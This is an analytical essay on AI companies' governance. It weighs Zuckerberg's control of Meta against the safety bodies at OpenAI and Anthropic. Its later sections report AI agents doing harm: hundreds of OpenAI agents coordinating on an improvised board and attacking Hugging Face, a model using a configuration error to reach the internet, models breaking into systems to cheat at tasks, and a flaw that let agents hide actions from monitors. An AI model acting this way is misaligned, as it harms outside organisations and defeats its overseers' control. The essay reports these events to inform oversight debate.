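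Meta held $82.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. Adding the proceeds of the stock and bonds it sold in the next five weeks gives about $135 billion, more than the $110 billion of deficits that S&P expects for 2026 and 2027 together. Meta could probably finance that level of spending through 2027 without new money from investors or lenders.

Meta's longer-term plans depend more on outsiders. Managers expect to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as fall 2026, according to Rijo. The special committee for the Class C plan worried that Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were already using up the available money. CNA reports that the committee also recognized that borrowing on this scale could hurt Meta's credit rating. This risk was one reason for selling stock instead.

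Lenders could put more pressure on Meta if its credit weakened. Earlier in 2026, S&P cut the software company Oracle to one notch above "junk", the grade for risky debt, because Oracle had borrowed so heavily. Many funds are not allowed to hold junk bonds, so a company that falls to that grade can find it much harder to borrow. Meta is far from that point. So far, the lawsuit that delayed its $60 billion Class C sale has obstructed its funding more than any lender has.

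### Whether investors have reacted to AI safety

The reports on these episodes attribute the falls to costs, weak growth, legal penalties and doubts about returns. They do not mention a dangerous capability, a missing safety test or a decision to publish a model's weights. S&P likewise cited Meta's spending, cash flow and debt as the reasons for its warning.

The launch of Muse in September 2026 comes closest to a test of whether investors restrain Meta. Employees reported privacy faults in the week of its release, but Meta's shares closed on September 24 at their highest level in about a year. Many things affect a share price, and investors may have thought the faults were easy to fix, but no lasting fall in the price pushed Zuckerberg to withdraw the product.

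Investors take notice of harm once it costs Meta money. The August settlement over teenagers' mental health could cost up to $18.6 billion, and the New Mexico penalty would cost $25 billion if it survives the appeal. But these costs arrive slowly. The New Mexico ruling came eight years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal became public, far too late to influence the decisions that caused it. Lenders have even less reason to act early, because they lose money only if Meta cannot repay them, and Meta's operations now bring in more than the $25 billion penalty in a single quarter.

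## What Meta's changes of course in AI show

Investors and lenders have done little to slow Meta's AI spending, so the company's direction depends heavily on what Zuckerberg wants. Since 2021 he has turned Meta toward the metaverse, rebuilt its AI division around an outsider, kept a leading model closed after years of publishing weights, and then begun publishing some weights again. Critics cite these changes as proof that nobody can restrain him, while defenders cite them as proof that he can act when a chief executive elsewhere would still be persuading a board.

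### What would count as evidence

Four questions help to decide between these readings:

- Who made the decision?
- Whom did that person consult, and did anyone object?
- Could anyone have stopped it?
- Would a company with ordinary governance have acted differently?

Meta's directors have always had the formal power to stop Zuckerberg, though they risked losing their seats if they used it. It is more useful to ask whether anyone tried to stop him and what happened.

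The comparison with ordinary companies matters most. Suppose 60 out of 100 founder-controlled companies in Meta's position would change course in a certain way, and 50 out of 100 ordinary companies would too. Meta's doing so would then be almost no evidence about the effect of founder control. If only 10 of the ordinary companies would do it, the change is six times as likely under a founder, and critics have a real argument. Nobody has such figures, but the behavior of Meta's rivals is a rough substitute.

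A dispute over Meta's content rules provides better evidence about consultation than outsiders have about its AI decisions. In April 2025 the Oversight Board complained that Meta had changed those rules "hastily", comparing the change with the company's regular procedure, which the Board knew well. This still doesn't show that Zuckerberg's votes were the cause, since a chief executive without extra votes can also skip a procedure.

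### The turn to the metaverse

Facebook's change of name to Meta in October 2021 required a charter amendment, so the directors must have approved it. But it is unclear how closely they examined Meta's subsequent spending on its metaverse division, Reality Labs, which cost far more than the new name. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) puts the total at tens of billions of dollars, spent on a metaverse "that few people wanted to live in".

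In October 2022 Brad Gerstner proposed a cap on this spending. Zuckerberg made other cuts but did not adopt the cap. Few rivals were making the same bet, so competition doesn't explain why he persisted. At a company with equal voting rights for all shares, an unhappy investor could have nominated rival directors for the 2023 annual meeting, and the threat alone might have produced a cap. But the shares had begun to recover by then, so the challenge might also have failed.

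The later reduction was slow. It came four and a half years after the change of name, when Zuckerberg had already found a project he cared about more. In May 2026 Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its staff. According to IBTimes UK's *The $145 Billion Lie?*, Reality Labs, integrity and cybersecurity were among the teams that lost the most, while the teams building AI models were largely safe.

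Some of the money did produce useful products, such as the division's glasses. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* that Meta once expected glasses would eventually need a built-in display, but AI has made simpler ones with a camera and speakers much more promising. Orion, Meta's most advanced pair, was too expensive to sell, and the company now uses it to test software. Bosworth has an interest in defending this work, and a few useful products don't show that they were worth tens of billions of dollars.

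Of the four changes of course, this one gives critics their best evidence. Zuckerberg heard a specific objection from a shareholder and rivals were not forcing him to act, yet he kept going for years. This is stronger evidence that his mistakes can last a long time than that he acts on whims.

### A phone call, a memo and $14.3 billion

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, the latest in a family of models whose weights it had published since 2023. Many in the industry called it a flop. Fortune (2025) reported that critics accused Meta of rushing the release and possibly inflating test results. Meta denied gaming the tests and blamed early bugs for the mixed performance. Bosworth's explanation is that Meta had used up its most advanced ideas on Llama 3 without noticing, so nobody was exploring what should come next. The company fell behind on techniques such as reasoning, in which a model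 works through a problem step by step.

That month Zuckerberg messaged Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and the two talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. According to Witman, its main principles were to rely on a small number of exceptional people and to be willing to start from scratch.

On June 12, Scale announced that Meta would invest $14.3 billion in it and that Wang would join Meta. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion and reportedly gave Meta 49% of the company in non-voting stock (Nusca, 2025). On June 30, Zuckerberg combined Meta's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs and made Wang the company's first chief AI officer. His memo to staff lists 11 researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Goldman (2025), who obtained it.

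Both men say Zuckerberg made the choice himself, but it was less sudden than the story of the phone call suggests. Zuckerberg wrote in his memo that he and Wang had worked together for several years. Exame's *Novo CEO da Meta?* (2026) reports that, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, the two discussed the job at meetings over several months of 2025. Zuckerberg also had outside advice on AI from Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, who spent a year in a Meta advisory group before joining Wang to run the new lab. It is unclear what the directors asked before the deal.

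The clearest warning came from the finance chief, Susan Li, after Wang had arrived. At an executive gathering in Hawaii in late 2025, she repeatedly took him aside to tell him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta was then preparing to commit what Zuckerberg loosely called $100 billion or $200 billion. In Cheeky Pint's transcript *Muse Wonder* (2026), he recalls of that moment, "We haven't seen the models yet". Wang's written progress report to executives around then contained hardly any detail, according to the Financial Times profile that Infobae's *Quién es Alexandr Wang, el joven prodigio de IA en Meta* (2026) summarizes.

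By Wang's account, Li was impressing on him that the model had to be good, not trying to stop the spending, so her warning was not quite an objection. Wang and Zuckerberg told the story in a podcast that came out on the day Meta released Muse Wonder, when the gamble seemed to have succeeded and they had good reason to make it sound dramatic. The podcast's host, John Collison, co-founded Stripe with his brother Patrick, who sits on Meta's board.

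Meta's rivals have also spent on AI at this scale. Goldman notes that Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and that both Microsoft and Google were spending tens of billions on data centers. OpenAI revised its own pay in response to Meta's recruiting, so the competition for researchers was real. Any large company that wanted to keep competing after a failure like Llama 4 would probably have spent heavily.

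It is harder to imagine another company choosing Wang. He was 28, and the Financial Times says he had never worked directly on training a model. A board with a list of candidates might well have preferred an experienced scientist, but that might have been a mistake, because eighteen months after Llama 4, Muse Wonder ranks among the most capable models. One success can't show that Zuckerberg chooses people reliably, but it supports the defenders' argument that a founder can take a chance on someone a committee would reject.

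This change of course looks like a competitive decision that Zuckerberg carried out in a personal way. It corrected a visible failure within about two months, though critics can fairly add that the failure also happened under him. Bosworth says the company had treated AI as "just one of many bets" until Llama 4 disappointed.

### How closely Zuckerberg manages the AI work

In September 2025 Zuckerberg said he was closely involved in the operations of the lab's core team, which then had about 50 members, and in hiring for it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*). He said he gave the team no deadlines because nobody knows how long research will take. Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), Wang's first long interview about the job, covers Zuckerberg's habit of delivering soup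 to researchers he hoped to hire. Bosworth says Zuckerberg went into "founder mode", a Silicon Valley term for a founder who runs things directly instead of delegating.

The harshest account comes from unnamed sources. In December 2025 the Financial Times cited several people familiar with the matter, who said Wang had complained privately to associates that Zuckerberg's micromanagement was suffocating and was slowing the work. Storyboard18's *Meta AI chief Alexandr Wang flags concerns over Mark Zuckerberg’s 'micromanagement'* (2025) relays the report. Outsiders can't tell who those people are or whether they heard the complaint from Wang. Wang and Zuckerberg seem to get on well in their joint podcast, but that is weak evidence against the report because few executives would criticize their boss in front of him.

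Even if the report is accurate, it shows only that Zuckerberg interferes a great deal, which chief executives without extra votes also do. The report matters more for safety than for the argument about votes, because if Zuckerberg directs Wang's work in detail, Wang's approval of a release adds less independent judgment than Meta's safety framework implies.

Researchers who left in the first months said little in public that bears on the question. Ethan Knight resigned from the core team after less than a month and went back to OpenAI. Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined from Google DeepMind in April 2025, wrote that he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk". Meta said that Agarwal and another departing employee, Avi Verma, had never started work with the core team. None of this is a complaint about Zuckerberg, and researchers whom several rich companies want to hire have many other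 reasons to move. Quiroz-Gutierrez also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta froze AI hiring indefinitely in August 2025, weeks after its recruiting spree, while it split the staff into four teams. The freeze could mean poor planning, or simply that Zuckerberg had most of the people he wanted.

A leaked recording of a staff meeting on July 2, 2026 gives a better view of how Zuckerberg handles bad news. He said that Meta's work on AI agents over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He also admitted that the reorganization after the May layoffs, which moved about 7,000 people into new AI groups, had not gone as cleanly as planned. He expected meaningful benefits within three to six months, and Meta released its Muse agent about two months later. The recording supports defenders of founder control in one respect, because he could evidently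 recognize a setback and tell his employees about it, but it doesn't show that anyone else could have made him respond.

### From open models to a closed one

In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would stop a few companies from holding all the power. By "open source" he means that Meta publishes a model's weights, though many people argue that Llama doesn't meet the strict definition. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, points out that Zuckerberg qualified his support that same year, saying on a podcast that a large enough jump in capabilities could make it unsafe to publish a model.

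| Date | What Zuckerberg said | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Open source is necessary for a good future with AI | Published the weights of its Llama models |
| July 2025 | Meta must be careful about what it publishes | Began work on a new family of models |
| April 8, 2026 | The Muse family will include new open models | Released Muse Spark without publishing its weights |
| August 10, 2026 | Meta will resume publishing some models | Published Muse Glimmer and promised a version of Muse Spark 1.2 |
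| October 12, 2026 | Meta is back at the frontier | Offered Muse Wonder through its own paid services |

On an investor call in July 2025, Zuckerberg said his thinking about publishing models had not "particularly changed", because Meta had always published some models and kept others, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. Meta had indeed done both, but it had built its reputation by publishing its leading Llama models, and in April 2026 it did not publish its leading model. At first it offered outside developers only a private preview for selected partners, which Fortune (2026) calls more restrictive than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

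It is unclear who decided to keep Muse Spark closed, or whether anyone at Meta argued against it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their leading models closed, so a company with ordinary governance would probably have kept the model closed too.

Money is a likely reason for the change. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* describes a turn toward models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to give Llama away because it didn't depend on selling access to models. That argument no longer held once Meta planned to sell access, so the change doesn't mean he adopted the earlier policy carelessly.

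Zuckerberg had cited safety in July 2025, and it may have contributed to Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed. But four months after launching that model, Meta promised to publish a version of a later Spark model. Unless its safeguards had improved a great deal in that time, safety was probably not the main reason.

Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed is therefore weak evidence of unchecked power. It does show how easily a founder can drop a principle he has stated publicly, since a policy he called necessary lasted about two years, and developers who had built products on Llama had no say in ending it. Still, if keeping the model closed is a mistake, it is a cautious one, because Meta can publish the weights later.

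### Back to open weights

Zuckerberg briefly explained the August 2026 return to open releases. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as saying that Meta would resume them "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". The headline of Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presents the return as another restart of a struggling strategy.

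The turn was less abrupt than that headline suggests. On the day Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Four months later Meta released one, Muse Glimmer. The return to open models was also partial, since Muse Glimmer is small and Meta does not appear to have published the weights of the much stronger Muse Wonder. By late 2026 Meta's policy was to publish some models and sell access to the best, which is close to what Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025.

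Competition again explains part of the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, reports Zuckerberg's complaint that American rules were helping foreign labs. Open models can also win Meta users and partners. In October, Wang announced an arrangement with Apple to run Meta's open-weight models on Macs, according to Infobae.

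OpenAI, Anthropic and Google face the same foreign competition, however, and ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) says that they have not followed Meta's approach. Meta's return to open models is therefore more likely than its earlier move to closed ones to reflect Zuckerberg's own beliefs. He argues that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, which will give large institutions more power over individuals. But Meta makes its money from advertising, so it loses less than Anthropic would by giving a model away. An ordinary chief executive at Meta could have made the same decision for that reason alone.

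The return was a modest change in policy, and there is little evidence that it was a whim. But it was the only one of the four changes that Meta could not reverse, and there is no public account of the directors reviewing the release. If Muse Glimmer is as harmless as Meta believes, any lack of review did no harm. Releasing a model like Muse Wonder in the same way, without a review by the directors, would be far more dangerous.

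Outsiders could see all four of these changes because each involved a new name, a large deal or a product, but they might not see the next one. In November 2026, Wang wrote that Zuckerberg had called on every lab, including Meta, to use the vast majority of its computing power to serve people and customers rather than to have AI improve itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). That call isn't binding, and if Zuckerberg changed his mind, Meta could move the computing power without releasing a model or telling its shareholders.

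## How rival AI companies' structures have held up under pressure

If Zuckerberg goes back on a safety promise, nobody else at Meta has the votes to hold him to it. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body with power over the board and a duty to a stated purpose, so supporters of mission-bound structures expect the two companies to do better. These bodies might never use that power, so the most important evidence is whether they have ever restrained people who stood to lose money.

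### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision without the other two, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They had the legal right to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company and investors had no vote.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in the company, offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Within five days, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

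Microsoft and OpenAI's employees could not outvote the directors, but they won because the company would have been worth little without its staff. Zuckerberg could use his votes to defeat a hostile board within days, and Altman defeated OpenAI's board almost as quickly without any such votes. Employees had a financial reason to back Altman, but many also admired him, and the board had explained little about its decision.

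Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is a poor test of whether a board can restrain a company over safety. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed him, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, trust and safety were hard to separate, because directors can't judge whether a product is safe if they can't rely on what management tells them.

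OpenAI later gave its directors more power over product launches but less over the chief executive. In September 2024 Altman left the Safety and Security Committee, which gained the authority to delay launches rather than only make recommendations, according to Fortune (2024). A year later the company's new bylaws made it harder to dismiss the chief executive.

### Who saved the nonprofit's control

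The attorneys general of California and Delaware, rather than the nonprofit's own board, defended the nonprofit's control of the business in OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions they obtained. Fortune (2025) reports that one of the most important was oversight by Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chairman.

This is the clearest case of someone restraining OpenAI against its investors' financial interests. Public officials did it, rather than the directors whose duty was to the mission. The officials could act only because OpenAI had started as a charity, and the law lets them supervise charities. No attorney general could have used that power on Meta, an ordinary company with no charitable assets to protect.

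The officials did not preserve the limits on investors' profits, and OpenAI also weakened the wording of its mission. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine annual tax filings, and that the 2025 form no longer mentioned safety. The rule that directors must put the mission ahead of profit on safety questions was introduced at about the same time, and it has more legal force than the mission statement in a tax filing.

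### What the safety committee has done

The best evidence of the committee's work is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data before a final review had caused delays many other times. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models he meant, how long they were delayed or why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee or that the delays were too short to matter much.

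The committee's part in OpenAI's worst safety failure is unknown. In July 2026 about 700 of the company's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be working separately on a hacking test. Not For Private Gain sets out the warnings that came first:

- On May 12, agents began exchanging messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems.
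- On June 27, the company's responders connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed hacking tests three days later.
- After the attack, about a week passed before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told its members about the earlier warnings. The power to stop a release would not have helped, because the agents did the damage during testing. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked about the test if it had known.

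It may not have had the staff to find out for itself. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring, so it is not neutral, but Taylor's description supports its complaint.

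OpenAI has since given the committee more expertise. In *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*, Taylor welcomes Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI safety in government. If he sits only on the Foundation's board, his appointment also fulfills OpenAI's promise to appoint a second such director by late October 2026.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

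After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 7 it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety.

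According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

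OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on August 28. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after identifying the risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. In the company's own tests, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems to cheat at a task, whereas an earlier model had tried in 56% of runs. But OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework when it rated Astra Critical, even though the framework was supposed to set out safeguards for Critical models before one existed.

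A second pause followed within weeks. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted about ten days at most.

On September 28 OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI also had to guard against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is stronger evidence of restraint than a short break in training, because OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold.

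The public record suggests that managers made all of these decisions. Neither of OpenAI's two posts about the August slowdown mentions an order from the Foundation, the safety committee or any other board body. Jain, who explained the September decision, is an employee.

| Decision at OpenAI | Who made it | Power used | Who stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing Altman, November 2023 | The nonprofit's board | Control over the company's leadership | Altman, Microsoft and employees with shares to sell |
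| Keeping the nonprofit in control, 2025 | OpenAI, under pressure from two attorneys general | Supervision of charities | Investors who preferred a conventional company |
| At least two delays to models, before May 2026 | The safety committee | Authority over releases | OpenAI and its investors |
| Slowing Astra and pausing training, August 2026 | Apparently management | The company's internal safety policy | OpenAI and its investors |
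| Pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Apparently management | Ordinary authority over research and products | OpenAI and its investors |

The committee may still have influenced the later decisions, because managers who know it can refuse a release have a reason to hold back a doubtful model themselves. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

But a company can make such decisions without a nonprofit parent. OpenAI's August pause resulted from an internal policy, and Meta has a similar one. Zuckerberg, however, can overrule Meta's policy without answering to a committee outside his voting control.

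OpenAI was also weakening some of its internal checks at the time. It dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. That change alone might not reduce the work, but the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of OpenAI's AI safety teams had also left recently, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

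In May, OpenAI published a second safety policy, and California law allows penalties if the company breaks it. That policy omits the promise to stop further development when a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI retained the promise in August, but only in its first policy, which carries less legal risk.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more powerful than it could control, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on.

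Someone who cares only about the mission could accept this argument, because less careful labs may reach dangerous capabilities first if the most careful one stops. But the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling, and it is strongest when rivals are close, which is when a lab is most tempted to cut corners.

Under earlier versions of the policy, the board had to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust doesn't appear to have objected in public. Its trustees may have agreed with the reasoning or deferred to the founders.

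Anthropic paused some work later in the year anyway. On August 31 it wrote that it had halted external hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had also broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Nothing public indicates that the Trust ordered the pause, so this looks like another decision by management.

The Trust's only visible actions so far have been appointments. In 2025 it appointed Reed Hastings, a Netflix co-founder and former Facebook director, to Anthropic's board, and he is now the lead independent director, according to The Standard. Choosing directors is the Trust's main power, but it has not publicly used that power against management.

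Anthropic's Trust has four of the company's seven board seats, but its hold on them is less secure than it seems. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust fills three of the seats directly. It nominates the fourth director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

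If Anthropic's Trust wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei and the other founders disagreed, it could fill three board seats with people who would vote against him. It would need one more vote, and the founders' committee could stop the Trust from replacing the director who held that vote. For this reason, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point.

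Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, too recently to judge the effect. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. A planned listing can encourage caution for a while, because a company about to sell shares has good reason to avoid a scandal.

### Alphabet and xAI

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, but neither has run the company since Sundar Pichai became its chief executive in 2019. They can replace the board, which can replace Pichai. Meta has no such check on its chief executive, though Page and Brin could use theirs to demand speed as easily as safety. They don't appear to have publicly overruled Pichai on a model, whether to speed up its release or make it safer.

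Alphabet also shows that a company's business can matter more than its structure. Google's founders have the votes to release its leading models openly, but the company keeps them closed and sells access to them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with theirs.

xAI is an example of a mission that had no separate body to defend it. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, and it reportedly gave up that status the following year. It has since joined SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says that listing concentrated power in Musk's hands, and contrasts it with Anthropic's plan to divide control among seven founders. A founder who controls the votes can drop a stated purpose about as easily as he adopted it.

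### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Industry leaders' responses, which Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported, did not divide according to how their companies are controlled.

| Leader | Who can remove him | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The board | Proposed the slowdown |
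| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Two thirds of the company's nonemployee directors | Endorsed it, then said companies should be able to improve models safely on their own |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | A board over which he has great power | Endorsed it |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | The board, whose members he can replace | Said each lab should set its own safe pace |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | A board that answers to ordinary shareholders | Said a company should pause if its product is unsafe, but opposed new regulations |

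Musk and Zuckerberg have similar power over their companies but took opposite positions on an AI slowdown. Huang, who has no special voting rights, sounded more like Zuckerberg than Altman did. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so Huang has a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown regardless of who controls Nvidia's shareholder votes.

Zuckerberg cited the delay of Muse and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He has a point, because a company that waits for a joint agreement has an excuse to carry on in the meantime.

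His argument is weaker when a lab loses customers by being cautious. Suppose a month of extra testing is worth $1 billion to a lab because it avoids lawsuits and lost trust. If the lab waits alone, it loses $3 billion of business to rivals. If all the labs wait, customers have nowhere else to go, and the delay costs the lab only $500 million. The lab would therefore pause only if its rivals did too.

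Toner has the same worry. She told WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that the companies, including Meta, are racing each other, and questioned whether they can be trusted to weigh the risks as the public would when "there's a competitor breathing down their neck". OpenAI and Anthropic did pause in the summer without waiting for each other, which supports Zuckerberg's view. But their pauses lasted weeks, so they don't show whether either company would pause for a year if safety required it.

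An endorsement requires little of a company, so the companies' later actions are better evidence. Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organizations can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them.

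In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that this is less than Altman promised, but welcomes the choice of evaluators. One of the four, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable.

In October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

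### Other explanations for the restraint

The beliefs of a company's leaders may explain both its structure and its caution. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 with strong views on safety and designed a trust to protect those views. They might have been just as careful without the trust. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so they have less to gain personally from rushing a product, though the charities they support would still benefit.

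Depending on business conditions, a pause can hurt a company less than it seems. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Altman discussed a joint pause with his staff that same month. When computing power is scarce, a company that trains less can serve more customers. Companies that buy AI agents also don't want ones that hack other businesses, so some caution makes commercial sense.

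Government pressure was rising too. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill when OpenAI slowed Astra in August, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI told the White House about the delay in advance, and it announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump. Leaders who fear strict new rules have a reason to show they can restrain themselves.

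OpenAI may also have paused because it had more to repair. Its agents carried out the largest known attack, and it later told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity. A Meta model broke into another company's system in the same period, and Meta doesn't appear to have announced a training pause afterward. But that incident was much smaller, and Meta blamed it on an outside tester's mistake.

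The comparison also covers very few companies. Suppose only two of the five main American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused training in 2026. Even if structure had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the two mission-bound labs were the ones that paused, because there are ten ways to choose two labs from five. The pattern would be suggestive at best, even before allowing for the other explanations.

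### Failure under pressure, or unusual restraint

Skeptics can say that mission-bound structures failed whenever large sums of money were at stake. OpenAI's board reversed its boldest decision within days, and its nonprofit had agreed to give up control before officials intervened. At Anthropic, the Trust raised no visible objection when the company withdrew its pledge to pause. The worst known AI hacking incident happened at the company with the most elaborate safety governance.

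OpenAI's managers accepted the safety committee's delays without a fight, and the company shelved a finished model while it was preparing to sell shares. Neither should have happened if money always won, so skeptics have to explain both. They also have to explain how the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions despite having strong reasons to avoid a fight with a popular company.

Supporters can answer that these companies showed more restraint than Meta, Alphabet and xAI have shown publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training, and a committee that does not depend on the chief executive delayed releases. On this view, the structures work mostly by affecting what managers expect, so a lack of open conflict does not show that the structures are weak.

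Supporters have more trouble explaining why almost every known act of restraint in 2026 came from managers, usually after something had already gone wrong. The safety committee and the Trust existed before the July attack, and neither is known to have tried to prevent it. If either had influence that left no trace, outsiders would have no way to tell.

A case in which a mission body refused a model release that managers wanted would help to decide between these accounts. Kolter's two formal requests may be such cases. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing when and why he made them in its annual mission report, first due around the end of October 2026.
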